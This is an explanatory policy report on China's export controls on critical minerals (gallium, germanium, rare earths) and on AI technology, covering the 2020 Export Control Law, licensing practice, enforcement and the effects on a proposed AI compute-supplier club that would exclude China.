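# China's Export Controls on Critical Minerals and AI Technology, and What They Mean for an AI Compute Club Without China

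## What are China's export controls, and what is a compute-supplier club?

China's export controls are rules that ban the export of listed goods and technologies or require government permission for it. Since 2023 Beijing has applied them to gallium, germanium, rare earths and other materials that China produces for most of the world, and it also restricts the export of some AI technology. The United States and several of its allies restrict exports of the chips that train and run AI models and of the machines that make those chips. Each side can therefore withhold something the other wants. A recurring idea in writing about AI governance is that the countries that make AI chips could form a club and decide together who may buy them. Some versions of the club would exclude China, but its members would still be buying materials from China.

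### How an export control works

Under an export control, a government lists certain items, and a company that wants to ship one abroad must apply for an export licence, stating the buyer and the intended use. Many listed items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. In China, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) writes the lists and issues the licences under the Export Control Law of 2020. Technologies are listed separately from goods, in the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export.

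A licence requirement still allows exports that MOFCOM approves. *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon* (Teer, 2026), a study for the European Union's foreign-policy research institute, reports that MOFCOM may grant an application quickly, leave it pending or, in rare cases, refuse it. If an item may affect national security, the ministry also needs the consent of the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission, which lengthens the wait. A foreign factory whose supplier has waited months for a decision is in much the same position as one facing a ban.

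This is why Beijing can tighten or loosen a control without changing the law. In April 2025 it began to require licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers outside China cut or temporarily stopped production, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy supply. MOFCOM then granted licences and volumes recovered. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), a US Geological Survey data sheet, reports that by the end of the year MOFCOM was issuing general licences, which cover repeated shipments, to selected exporters. The April rule stayed in force throughout, and only the handling of applications changed.

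In December 2024, China also issued a notice that barred, in principle, all exports to the United States of dual-use items related to the metals gallium, germanium and antimony. It suspended that clause in November 2025 for a year and has now extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). An American chipmaker can now buy Chinese gallium if MOFCOM approves the sale, since the licence requirement for all countries still applies. Another clause of the notice, which forbids dual-use exports to American military users, remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

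Some export controls are extraterritorial, meaning they cover goods that companies make or trade abroad, usually because the goods contain material from the controlling country or depend on its technology. American chip controls have worked this way for years. China issued a similar rule for rare earths in October 2025 but has since suspended it.

### Mining and refining

Mining takes ore out of the ground, and refining turns it into metal or oxide pure enough for a factory to use. The two often happen in different countries, and China usually has much more control over refining than over mining.

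Rare earths show why. They are 17 metallic elements, fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to be worth mining. Miners crush and mill the ore and concentrate the useful minerals. A chemical plant then separates the mixture into oxides of single elements, which is the hard part because the elements are chemically so similar. Other plants turn the oxides into metal, the metal into alloy, and the alloy into permanent magnets. The IEA estimates that magnets account for about 95% of spending on rare earths. Most strong magnets use neodymium and praseodymium, often with small amounts of dysprosium and terbium to keep them working at high temperatures. Dysprosium and terbium are heavy rare earths, a group that *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) lists as terbium, dysprosium, holmium, erbium, thulium, ytterbium and lutetium, with yttrium usually added.

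A country can mine rare earths and still lack the capacity to process most of them. The US Geological Survey estimates that in 2024 the United States mined about 45,500 tons of rare earths in concentrate, produced only 4,300 tons of compounds and metals, and exported 37,500 tons of ores and compounds.

Gallium and germanium, by contrast, are mostly by-products. Gallium is a soft metal that refineries recover while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 parts per million of it. Manufacturers combine it with arsenic or nitrogen to make semiconductors for radio, lasers and power electronics. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) puts China's share of primary production at 99%. Germanium comes from zinc ores and the ash of certain coals, and its largest use in the United States is in the glass of fibre-optic cables. China is the leading producer of germanium too, but *Germanium*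 (Tolcin, 2026) gives no share and warns that the available estimates are difficult to verify. Teer's figure for China's share, 74% in 2024, down from 83% a year earlier, is therefore less certain than the one for gallium.

China's shares of world production, by stage:

| Material | Mining, or mining of the source ore | Refining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four magnet rare earths (2024) | 60% | 91% | IEA |
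| Heavy rare earths | 84% (dysprosium only) | close to 100% | Teer |
| Gallium | 18% of bauxite, 32% of zinc | 99% | Teer for ores, Schnebele for refining |
| Germanium | 32% of zinc, about half of coal ash | 74% | Teer |

China's share of finished rare-earth magnets was even higher, at 94% in 2024. Its share of mining depends on which rare earths are counted. Johnston estimates that China mined 270,000 of 390,000 tons in 2025, or about 69%, across all rare earths, not just the four that matter most for magnets.

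Geology cannot explain the gallium row, because China mines less than a fifth of the world's bauxite but produces nearly all of its gallium. According to Teer, almost 90% of gallium refining and over half of germanium refining took place in the West in 1990. Refining is dirty, particularly for rare earths, whose ores often contain thorium and uranium. It is also a poor business for a private newcomer, because the markets are tiny (American companies imported about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025) and China has spare capacity. Its plants could produce 1.6 million kilograms of gallium a year, while world output is about 900,000. Teer argues that Chinese overproduction and stockpiles can push prices below what a competitor needs to survive. More broadly, China has at least 70% of world mining or refining for 17 of the 34 raw materials that the EU classes as critical.

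### How an AI chip is made

The positions are reversed at the other end of the supply chain. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the processors in AI data centres combine a logic die (the piece of silicon that does the calculating), stacks of very fast memory, and a package that joins them. Making one takes about six steps.

1. Design. Engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software. The United States leads in both the chips and the software. Three firms hold 74% of the market for design tools, and one, the American company Nvidia, supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints that relies partly on analysts' estimates.
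2. Wafers and chemicals. Chips start as thin discs of very pure silicon, which factories coat with light-sensitive chemicals. Japan is a leading source of both, and five firms make 90% of the world's silicon wafers.
3. Machines. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. American and Japanese firms build much of the other equipment.
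4. Fabrication. A factory builds up the circuits layer by layer. TSMC, in Taiwan, does about 90% of this work for advanced chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, and finishes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the product ships.
5. Memory. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. The largest of the three has about 57% of the market.
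6. Packaging and assembly. TSMC also runs the main process for joining logic and memory in one package, about eight weeks before shipment. Other firms test the chips and build them into servers.

Epoch AI concludes that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging that year, but only about 12% of advanced logic production.

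China has the refineries in this chain. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), it also has large capacity in older kinds of chip, assembly and testing, and electronics manufacturing, and its equipment and design firms are developing quickly, though it remains constrained in several advanced segments. The advanced steps are mostly done in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

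China's gallium production and ASML's EUV lithography machines are both chokepoints, meaning stages of a supply chain that one country or firm dominates and that others cannot quickly replace. Only ASML has learned to make EUV machines, whereas Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all produced gallium into the 2010s before stopping.

### What a compute-supplier club is for

"Compute" is shorthand for the chips, servers and data centres that train and run AI models. A compute-supplier club is a group of countries that make AI chips or their inputs and coordinate who may buy them. The short list of countries above makes the idea plausible, since a handful of governments could in principle control all trade in the most advanced chips and inputs. Supporters have at least three reasons for wanting such a club, and the reasons are not fully compatible.

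The oldest is to deny chips to a rival. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and has since worked with allies on controls over chips, chipmaking machines and other inputs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the 2022 controls the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime. Denial can also target actors other than states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from rogue actors.

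Members may also want to secure their own supply of the inputs they must buy, so countries that make no advanced chips can be useful members. Teer proposes a coalition of Europe, the other G7 countries, South Korea and Australia that would finance new mines and refineries, guarantee their output a minimum price, and favour members' materials through tariffs and public purchasing. It would also invite countries with ore or processing plants, such as Malaysia, Brazil and Indonesia. Pax Silica, a US-led coalition that excludes China and covers AI supply chains from minerals to chips, is partly a club of this kind.

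The remaining purpose is to make access to chips conditional on safety rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sketches a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that accepted safeguards, and that an international AI agency found to be complying, could buy the best chips in quantity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would likewise allow sales only to member countries. Chip sales to members would normally go through, but sales of chipmaking machines would not be presumed acceptable, because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) follows a softer model, President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and would have the United States and its democratic allies use their lead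 in AI to advance security and prosperity more widely.

China's place depends on the club's purpose. A club meant to deny chips to China must exclude China, and gives Beijing the clearest motive to withhold materials in return. A club meant to secure supply aims to rely less on China as a supplier. A club based on safety conditions does not need to exclude China, provided Beijing accepts the conditions and the other members believe its acceptance is sincere.

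### The main Chinese controls, 2020 to November 2026

Teer pairs each of five of China's controls on materials with an earlier American or US-led measure. China announced four of the five within ten days of the earlier measure.

- August 2020: China adds recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what an app's user sees next, to its technology catalogue.
- 17 October 2020: China passes the Export Control Law, in force from 1 December.
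- 3 July 2023: MOFCOM announces licence requirements for gallium and germanium, in force from August.
- 20 October 2023: It does the same for graphite.
- December 2023: China bans exports of rare-earth processing and refining technology, a step noted in the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*; Teer dates earlier bans on some of this technology to 2008.
- 15 August 2024: MOFCOM announces controls on antimony.
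- 1 October 2024: A tracing system starts, under which rare-earth miners, refiners and exporters must map their sales.
- December 2024: New regulations on dual-use exports take effect, and China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.
- 4 February 2025: Controls follow on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium.
- 4 April 2025: Seven rare earths, and magnets containing them, come under licence.
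- 9 October 2025: China announces controls on five more rare earths, on battery technology and, in Notice 61, on some goods made abroad.
- November 2025: China suspends the October controls and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, each for a year.
- January 2026: China tightens controls on dual-use exports to Japan.
- October 2026: China publishes draft controls on AI technologies, including models, agents and chip designs.
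- 9 November 2026: MOFCOM extends the suspension of the October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).
- 24 November 2026: MOFCOM extends the suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States to 27 January 2027.

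## What powers does the 2020 Export Control Law give Beijing?

The Export Control Law lets the Chinese government require a licence for almost any export it regards as a security risk, ban sales to a whole country or a single company, and penalise people abroad who break its rules. Before 2020, ministries ran export controls under separate regulations. The government had long wanted to bring those powers into one national framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020). NPC Observer's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* records that MOFCOM drafted the law and that public consultation on it began in June 2017. That was more than five years before Washington's chip controls of October 2022, so the law was not originally a response to them.

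### What the law allows

Article 2 of the *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2020, official English text) defines an export as sending a controlled item out of the country or providing one to a foreign organisation or a foreigner. Controlled items include technical data. On a plain reading, a Chinese engineer who gives controlled drawings to a foreign colleague in Shanghai has exported them.

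Besides the permanent control list, Article 9 allows temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years at a time. These need approval from the State Council, or from the State Council and the Central Military Commission. With the same approval, Article 10 allows a ban on exporting an item altogether, or to one country, organisation or person. The suspended ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is one example.

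Under the catch-all in Article 12, an exporter of an unlisted item must still apply for a licence if it knows, or should know, that the export may endanger national security or interests, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or aid terrorism. The law does not define "interests". The exporter must also apply if the authorities notify it of any of these risks, so MOFCOM can bring an unlisted product under control by contacting the company that sells it, without changing the published list.

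Under Article 18, the authorities keep an entity control list of foreign importers and end users with whom Chinese exporters may not trade in controlled items. A company can be listed if it breaks an end-use promise, uses controlled items for terrorism, or "may endanger national security or interest". An exporter with a special reason to sell to a listed company can apply for permission.

A company that exports a million yuan's worth of gallium without a licence faces a fine of 5 to 10 million yuan, and one that sells the same amount to a listed buyer faces 10 to 20 million. Shippers, customs agents, online platforms and banks that knowingly help also face fines. Exporting without a licence can also be a crime.

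Three of the last articles of the Export Control Law look beyond China's borders:

- Article 44 makes organisations and individuals abroad legally liable if they break the law's export-control rules and so endanger China's security and interests, or obstruct its non-proliferation obligations. It names no penalty and no procedure. In practice its force probably depends on whether the offender has staff, assets or suppliers in China.
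- Article 45 extends the law to transit, transshipment and re-export, but does not define re-export.
- Article 48 allows China to act against any country or region that endangers its security or interests "by abusing export control measures".

Article 48 is the reciprocity clause. The official translation uses "counter measures", while China Justice Observer (2020), a legal website, uses "equivalent measures", which would suggest that the response should match the offence. Neither version defines abuse, specifies who decides whether it has happened, or limits the response to export controls.

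### Order 792 and goods made abroad

Much of the law is too general to apply without further rules. The State Council issued those rules for dual-use items in Order 792, the *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), in force since 1 December 2024. The order replaced four older sets of rules on nuclear, missile, biological and chemical items. It allows MOFCOM to extend a temporary control twice, so an item can stay under temporary control for six years without joining the permanent list. Shipments from the mainland to Hong Kong count as exports.

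Article 49 is the part that matters most to manufacturers elsewhere. It concerns transfers that take place entirely outside China, and it covers three kinds of item:

1. dual-use items made abroad that contain specific Chinese dual-use items, such as a missile component assembled in Europe with Chinese magnets;
2. dual-use items made abroad with specific Chinese technologies or other dual-use items, such as a controlled alloy produced with a Chinese refining process;
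3. specific dual-use items from China that someone abroad resells, such as germanium passed from a trader in one country to a factory in another.

Article 49 does not control any of these by itself. MOFCOM decides which items count, and it "may require" compliance for transfers to particular countries, organisations or individuals. Article 49 also sets no minimum share of Chinese content. A foreign manufacturer therefore cannot work out its exposure from the regulation and has to follow MOFCOM's notices. Notice 61 was the first to cover foreign-made goods, as Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes. Notice 61 is suspended, but Article 49 remains in force, and MOFCOM could issue another such notice.

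### How the design compares with American rules

*China's new export control regulations*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, describes the resemblance to American law as deliberate and compares Article 49 to two American rules. The de minimis rule extends US control to foreign-made products that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule extends it to those made with certain American technology or equipment. Washington has used the two rules to keep ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron from selling advanced chipmaking machines to Chinese customers.

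The chief difference is that Article 49 gives MOFCOM more discretion. American regulations state the conditions under which a foreign product needs a licence, whereas Article 49 lets MOFCOM choose whether to set any. Notice 61 did set a threshold, at just 0.1% of a product's value, according to Freshfields' *China intensifies export controls over rare earths and related technologies*.

China's entity control list plays much the same role as the US Entity List, but the two countries have treated subsidiaries differently. According to the trade scholar Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, the US Commerce Department published a rule in September 2025 that automatically extended restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Order 792 has no such general rule. Its nearest equivalent only bars a wholly foreign-owned company in China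 from using the easier forms of licence if its parent is on the list.

Order 792 also lets MOFCOM verify how foreign buyers use Chinese goods, and a buyer that does not cooperate can lose access to the faster procedures. But under Article 38, people and companies in China may not accept an export-control visit or on-site inspection by a foreign government without MOFCOM's consent, and in serious cases the fine is up to 3 million yuan. This would be an obstacle for a compute-supplier club that wanted to check how Chinese customers used its chips.

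### How a licence application proceeds

Suppose a Chinese refiner wants to sell gallium to a wafer maker in Germany. The written procedure goes as follows.

1. **Classification.** The refiner works out whether its product is controlled. If it cannot tell, it can ask MOFCOM, which must answer "in a timely fashion".
2. **Filing.** It submits an application form, the contract, a technical description or test report, identity documents for its managers and agents, and documents on the end user and end use. MOFCOM can ask for anything else it wants.
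3. **The end-user statement.** The German company states what it will do with the gallium. It must promise not to change that use or pass the metal on without MOFCOM's permission. The ministry can also demand a certificate from a German government agency.
4. **Review.** MOFCOM considers national security and interests, China's international obligations, the sensitivity of the item, the destination, the end user and use, and the exporter's record. It has 45 working days to decide, or about nine weeks, counted from the day it accepts the application.
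5. **Referral.** If the case has to go to the State Council or the Central Military Commission because of its effect on national security and interests, the 45-day limit no longer applies.
6. **Shipment.** The refiner shows the licence to customs, which can hold the goods if it suspects a problem. Afterwards the refiner reports on the shipment's arrival and use.

Even without a referral, a wait of several months can comply with the rules as written, because days spent identifying the product, consulting experts or inspecting the exporter or buyer do not count towards the 45. Order 792 attaches no consequence to a late decision and does not treat silence as approval. If MOFCOM refuses, the exporter can ask for an administrative review, but Article 41 of the Export Control Law makes the outcome final.

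The type of licence makes a large difference to the buyer. A single-item licence covers one export to one end user and lasts up to a year. A general licence covers repeated shipments to one or more end users for up to three years, but only exporters with an internal compliance system, an export record and fairly stable customers can apply. Some routine exports, such as repaired goods returning to a customer, need only registration before each shipment. In September 2025 MOFCOM proposed limiting each licence to one customs declaration, according to MLex's *China's Mofcom seeks feedback on draft regulations on dual-use export licenses* (2025).

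MOFCOM can also cut off supply after granting a licence. It can suspend the licence if the circumstances behind it change significantly, and withdraw it if it then finds a serious security risk.

The applications also give Beijing information. Chinese suppliers now ask foreign companies much more detailed questions about their operations, customers and intended uses, including matters the companies may regard as confidential, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths* (2026). A ministry that reads thousands of such answers can learn which factories depend on which materials, and can use that to choose what to restrict next.

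### The technology catalogue has a different legal basis

Most of China's explicit controls on AI are in the technology catalogue, which MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issue under the Foreign Trade Law and the Regulations on Technology Import and Export, not under the Export Control Law. The legislature revised the Foreign Trade Law in December 2025, and the new text, *中华人民共和国对外贸易法* (2025), took effect on 1 March 2026.

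| | Dual-use controls | Technology catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Main legal basis | Export Control Law, Order 792 | Foreign Trade Law, technology trade regulations |
| What they cover | Goods, technologies and services | Technologies |
| Permitted grounds | National security and interests, international obligations | Twelve grounds, including support for a domestic industry |
| Products made abroad | Article 49 | No equivalent in the Foreign Trade Law |
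| Fine for a large unlicensed export | 5 to 10 times turnover | 1 to 5 times illegal gains, unless another law sets the penalty |
| Challenge to a decision | Administrative review, which is final | Administrative review or a lawsuit |

The permitted grounds are the most important row for AI. Article 18 of the Foreign Trade Law allows the government to restrict a technology to protect security or public morals, or to establish a particular domestic industry or speed up its growth. The last of the twelve grounds covers any other case in which a restriction is necessary. The government can therefore add a video recommendation algorithm to the catalogue even if the algorithm has no military use.

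A catalogue control applies when someone transfers a technology, even if nothing moves, whereas a dual-use control on gallium applies when the metal leaves China. In October 2026, when the two ministries proposed adding more AI technologies to the catalogue, MOFCOM (2026) ordered companies to register certain deals in advance until the revision takes effect. The order covers deals in which a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control while owning it. Selling an AI start-up to a foreign buyer can thus be a technology export even if its engineers and servers stay in China.

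The catalogue is weaker than the dual-use list in one respect, because the Foreign Trade Law contains nothing like Article 49. A catalogue entry for an AI model would not by itself give MOFCOM a claim over foreign products built with that model. But the dual-use list can cover technologies too. If Beijing moved an AI technology to that list, the higher fines would apply, and MOFCOM could invoke Article 49 against dual-use products that foreign companies made with the technology. MOFCOM did something close to this in October 2025, when it extended dual-use controls to rare-earth items made abroad with Chinese technology. It has not yet done so for AI models, and doing so would be a more serious step than adding entries to the catalogue.

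### Enforcement since 2025

In 2025, China both added export controls and tightened enforcement. *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (Jiang, Xiong and Shi, 2026), a law-firm review, describes closer coordination between agencies and better technical monitoring, with strategic minerals among the main concerns. In April 2026, the customs administration added two fields to its export declaration, a control code and supporting details, which exporters must fill in where applicable, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026).

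Chinese authorities have also acted against individuals in their campaign against mineral smuggling. In May 2026 they detained two Japanese employees of a large Japanese company in Dalian, reportedly over rare-earth items. Morgan Lewis calls this one of the first known detentions of foreigners in such a case. The following month, a Chinese optics company disclosed that Shanghai's customs police had placed its chairman under compulsory measures. The police suspected the company of declaring lenses that contained germanium as ordinary optical glass, and had reportedly reviewed about three years of its export records. Cases like these can reduce exports even when licensing policy stays the same, because suppliers who fear prosecution may turn down sales that the rules would allow.

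On 24 June 2026 MOFCOM issued Announcement 26, which invites any organisation or individual to report violations involving strategic minerals, according to a translation of the notice (MOFCOM, 2026). MLex reported in *China asks public to report illegal dual-use strategic mineral exports* (2026) that a hotline and an online platform opened on 1 July, with financial rewards for informants, and that the scheme covers 13 types of violation. These violations include sending goods through a third country, taking a controlled product apart to ship it as components, and failing to seek a licence under the catch-all. Passing on controlled know-how through a job, a consultancy or joint research also counts, according to the law firm CMS in *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*.

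Much of this conduct was already illegal. Order 792 has punished evasion by disassembly since 2024, and the ban on accepting foreign inspections without consent dates from the same year. Announcement 26 mainly raises the chance of getting caught, since a competitor or a dismissed employee now has a reason to report violations.

### Lists of foreign companies

MOFCOM used the entity control list heavily in 2026, and often said openly that it was retaliating. On 22 June it added ten American organisations. Most work in defence or drones, but two, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to supply rare earths from outside China. The formal announcement cited national security and non-proliferation. Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson separately linked the listings to Washington's decision to name more Chinese firms as military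 companies.

The American list behind the dispute mainly affects procurement. The Pentagon may not contract directly with the companies on it, and from June 2027 it may not buy goods or services they produce, as Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) explains. China's response goes further in one respect, because it forbids Chinese exporters to send dual-use items to the ten organisations and forbids anyone in any country to pass them dual-use items that originated in China. A Korean trader who sold Chinese gallium to one of them would therefore break Chinese law.

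The July listings matched the EU's sanctions more closely. The EU had sanctioned 14 companies from China and Hong Kong, and on 24 July MOFCOM listed 14 European organisations, including semiconductor firms, universities and research institutes. CMS reports that the ministry presented the measure as a response to the EU's decision. Beijing did not need the reciprocity clause in Article 48 in either case, because Article 18 lets MOFCOM decide for itself whether a foreign company may endanger China's security or interests.

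Beijing has used these powers most broadly against Japan. In January 2026 MOFCOM banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users and for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's armed forces. In February it placed 40 Japanese organisations on its two lists of foreign companies (Jiang and Xiong), and in June it added another 40, half of them to the watch list.

The watch list, the milder of the two, is for foreign buyers whose end use MOFCOM cannot verify. They can still buy Chinese dual-use items, but their suppliers must apply for a licence for each sale, submit a risk assessment and promise that the goods will not help Japan's military. The 45-day limit does not apply to these applications, according to CMS's *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit*. A company on the watch list may therefore wait indefinitely without receiving a refusal.

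MOFCOM can also tighten licensing for one category of goods going to a single country. On 5 August 2026 it ordered strict case-by-case review of exports of drones, key drone parts and related technology to the United States, and excluded them from simplified procedures.

### Other Chinese laws of 2026

Several new rules give Beijing options beyond export licences, including some that concern people and ownership. State Council provisions on outbound investment took effect on 1 July. Rong (2026), in the magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that the technology catalogue identifies the technologies to protect, while these provisions govern where AI companies move their staff and shares. Since 15 September, State Council Order 841 has also allowed authorities to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules and may endanger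 industrial or technological security. The exit ban has no maximum length, according to the Shenzhen bulletin, although the person can normally appeal. It may deter an AI engineer from taking unpublished methods to a foreign employer more than a fine would.

Other rules deal with foreign companies that reduce their business with China. Article 40 of the revised Foreign Trade Law allows MOFCOM to restrict trade with a foreign company that seriously harms Chinese firms by breaking off normal dealings with them or discriminating against them. State Council Decree 834, on supply chain security, applies to similar conduct. After an investigation under the decree, the authorities can restrict a foreign company's trade and investment and bar its staff from China. MOFCOM issued procedures for these investigations in June. CMS notes that the authorities could use the decree to punish companies for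 trying to depend less on Chinese supply.

If a compute-supplier club required its chipmakers to drop Chinese suppliers, those companies could face an investigation in China for obeying their own governments. Beijing also has a new regulation against what it considers improper foreign jurisdiction. According to a later issue of the Shenzhen bulletin, the Ministry of Justice applied it in August 2026 to the EU, which had sought information from Chinese entities while investigating the retailer JD.com under EU rules on foreign subsidies.

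## What did the 2023 controls on gallium and germanium do?

The licence requirement stopped almost all Chinese exports of gallium and germanium for two months in 2023 and kept them far below normal for two more. Prices abroad rose for years afterwards, and germanium metal in Europe cost about three times as much in 2025 as in 2023. But gallium was easier to get than germanium, and American factories used nearly as much of it in 2025 as in 2022, even though China banned its sale to the United States for most of 2025.

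### Why these two metals

MOFCOM said the controls were meant to protect national security and interests, a reason that would fit many materials. Some features of gallium and germanium make them unusually good candidates for export controls.

First, gallium and germanium are both by-products. Alumina refineries decide how much bauxite to process based on the aluminium market, and zinc smelters base their output on the zinc market. If the price of gallium doubles, a refinery that already recovers it may extract a little more, but it won't process extra bauxite to get it. Supply can even fall during a shortage. In late November 2023, when germanium was scarce, Nyrstar suspended zinc mines in Tennessee whose ore contains it. Tolcin reports that zinc prices had fallen and costs had risen. Most of the gallium and germanium in mined ore is never recovered. Output can grow a lot only if refineries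 that now discard the metals install equipment to recover them.

Beijing also had little revenue to lose. China exported 94.4 metric tons of gallium in 2022, worth about $41 million at that year's average American import price.

Both metals have military uses. Radar and electronic warfare equipment contains chips made of gallium arsenide or gallium nitride, and Schnebele knows of no effective substitute for them in many defence uses. Germanium is transparent to part of the infrared spectrum, so manufacturers make night-vision lenses from it. It also forms the base layer of the solar cells that power many satellites. Civilian buyers often have more choice. For instance, special glass can replace germanium in some infrared lenses, and silicon competes with gallium arsenide in solar cells and some phone amplifiers.

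### Exports and prices after August 2023

On 3 July 2023, MOFCOM and the customs administration announced that eight gallium items and six germanium items would need export licences from 1 August, according to Deloitte's *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023). This gave foreign buyers four weeks to stock up. Mining Weekly's *China exported no germanium, gallium in Aug after export curbs* (2023) reports that germanium exports more than doubled between June and July, then fell to zero in August.

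Chinese exports of the two metals, in kilograms:

| Period | Gallium | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly average, 2022 | 7,900 | 3,600 |
| July 2023 | 5,150 | 8,630 |
| August 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| September 2023 | 0 | 1 |
| October 2023 | 250 | 648 |
| November 2023 | 1,530 | 721 |
| December 2023 | 7,030 | 3,400 |

The germanium figures from August onwards are Tolcin's. The gallium figures for October and November come from the South China Morning Post's *China's gallium export volume for December hit highest level since July*. The December gallium figure comes from Fastmarkets' *China's gallium export control continues to squeeze market, despite higher December exports*.

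The permit procedure alone could have caused the two months without exports, even if the ministry meant to approve every application. A Chinese trader and a producer told Mining Weekly that permits took around 45 working days, and 45 working days from 1 August ends in early October, which is when exports resumed. The low exports in October and November and the treatment of American buyers are harder to explain by processing time. China exported no germanium metal to the United States between August and December, and Fastmarkets reported in February 2024 that no gallium had gone there since the controls began. By then, some exporters had been waiting four or five months for a decision. Licensing was already working much like a ban on direct sales to American customers, more than a year before China announced one.

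Gallium exports in 2023 were less than half those of 2022, but the controls don't explain the whole drop, because exports had already fallen before licensing began. Shipments from January to August were down 58% on a year earlier, and licensing applied for only the last month of that period.

At first, gallium became cheaper in China, where unsold metal piled up, and more expensive elsewhere. The Chinese spot price fell 9% in August 2023. By early February 2024, a kilogram cost $500 to $550 in Rotterdam and about $300 in China. Transport costs are too small to explain a gap of roughly $200 to $250 a kilogram, so most of it was probably the cost of getting metal out of China with a licence.

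The licensing procedure also made it hard for foreign companies to rebuild their stocks. Fastmarkets found that traders outside China effectively could not buy gallium to hold in reserve, because they had to name an end user and metal in reserve does not have one yet. As stocks abroad ran down, the Chinese price also rose, from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to Schnebele.

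The price of germanium rose further. It averaged $1,392 a kilogram in Europe in 2023, $1,991 in 2024 and $4,100 in 2025, and reached $5,380 in October 2025. Demand may account for some of this, since the Belgian refiner Umicore had reported strong orders from the space industry, but Chinese exports also fell again after recovering in December 2023. China exported 36,656 kilograms of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023 and 7,520 in the same months of 2025, a drop of almost 80%. Tolcin lists Russia, Belgium, Germany and Japan as the main destinations.

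### The ban of December 2024 and its suspension

China widened the controls in 2024. Antimony, a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants, came under licence on 15 September together with superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, as Thomson Reuters' *China implements new export controls on antimony and superhard materials* (2024) sets out. On 3 December, a day after Washington tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, MOFCOM issued Notice 46, which applied only to the United States. In the translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) is less than a page long and has three operative parts:

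1. Nobody may export any Chinese dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes.
2. "In principle", China will not permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Exports of graphite face stricter checks on the user and the use.
3. Any person or organisation, in any country, that passes Chinese-made items to an American buyer in breach of these rules is legally liable.

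The broad ban on re-export was new to Chinese export rules, according to Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US*. It relied on Article 49 of Order 792. American buyers had already lost most of their direct supply, so closing the route through other countries was probably the bigger practical change, at least on paper.

The following month, the government proposed tighter restrictions on the technology for extracting gallium. They took effect in July 2025 through the technology catalogue, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025) reports. A foreign alumina refinery that wants to start recovering gallium may therefore need Beijing's permission to use the Chinese process.

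On 9 November 2025, after the American and Chinese presidents had met in Busan, South Korea, MOFCOM suspended the second clause of Notice 46 until 27 November 2026. The law firm Pillsbury quotes a related commitment to issue general licences for these metals to benefit American users and their suppliers. On 24 November 2026, China announced that it was extending the suspension to 27 January 2027. In Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, points out that this roughly matches the end of the two countries' tariff truce on 10 January. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that the extension showed goodwill and flexibility. Both may be right, but such a short extension also lets Beijing bring back the ban soon after the truce ends.

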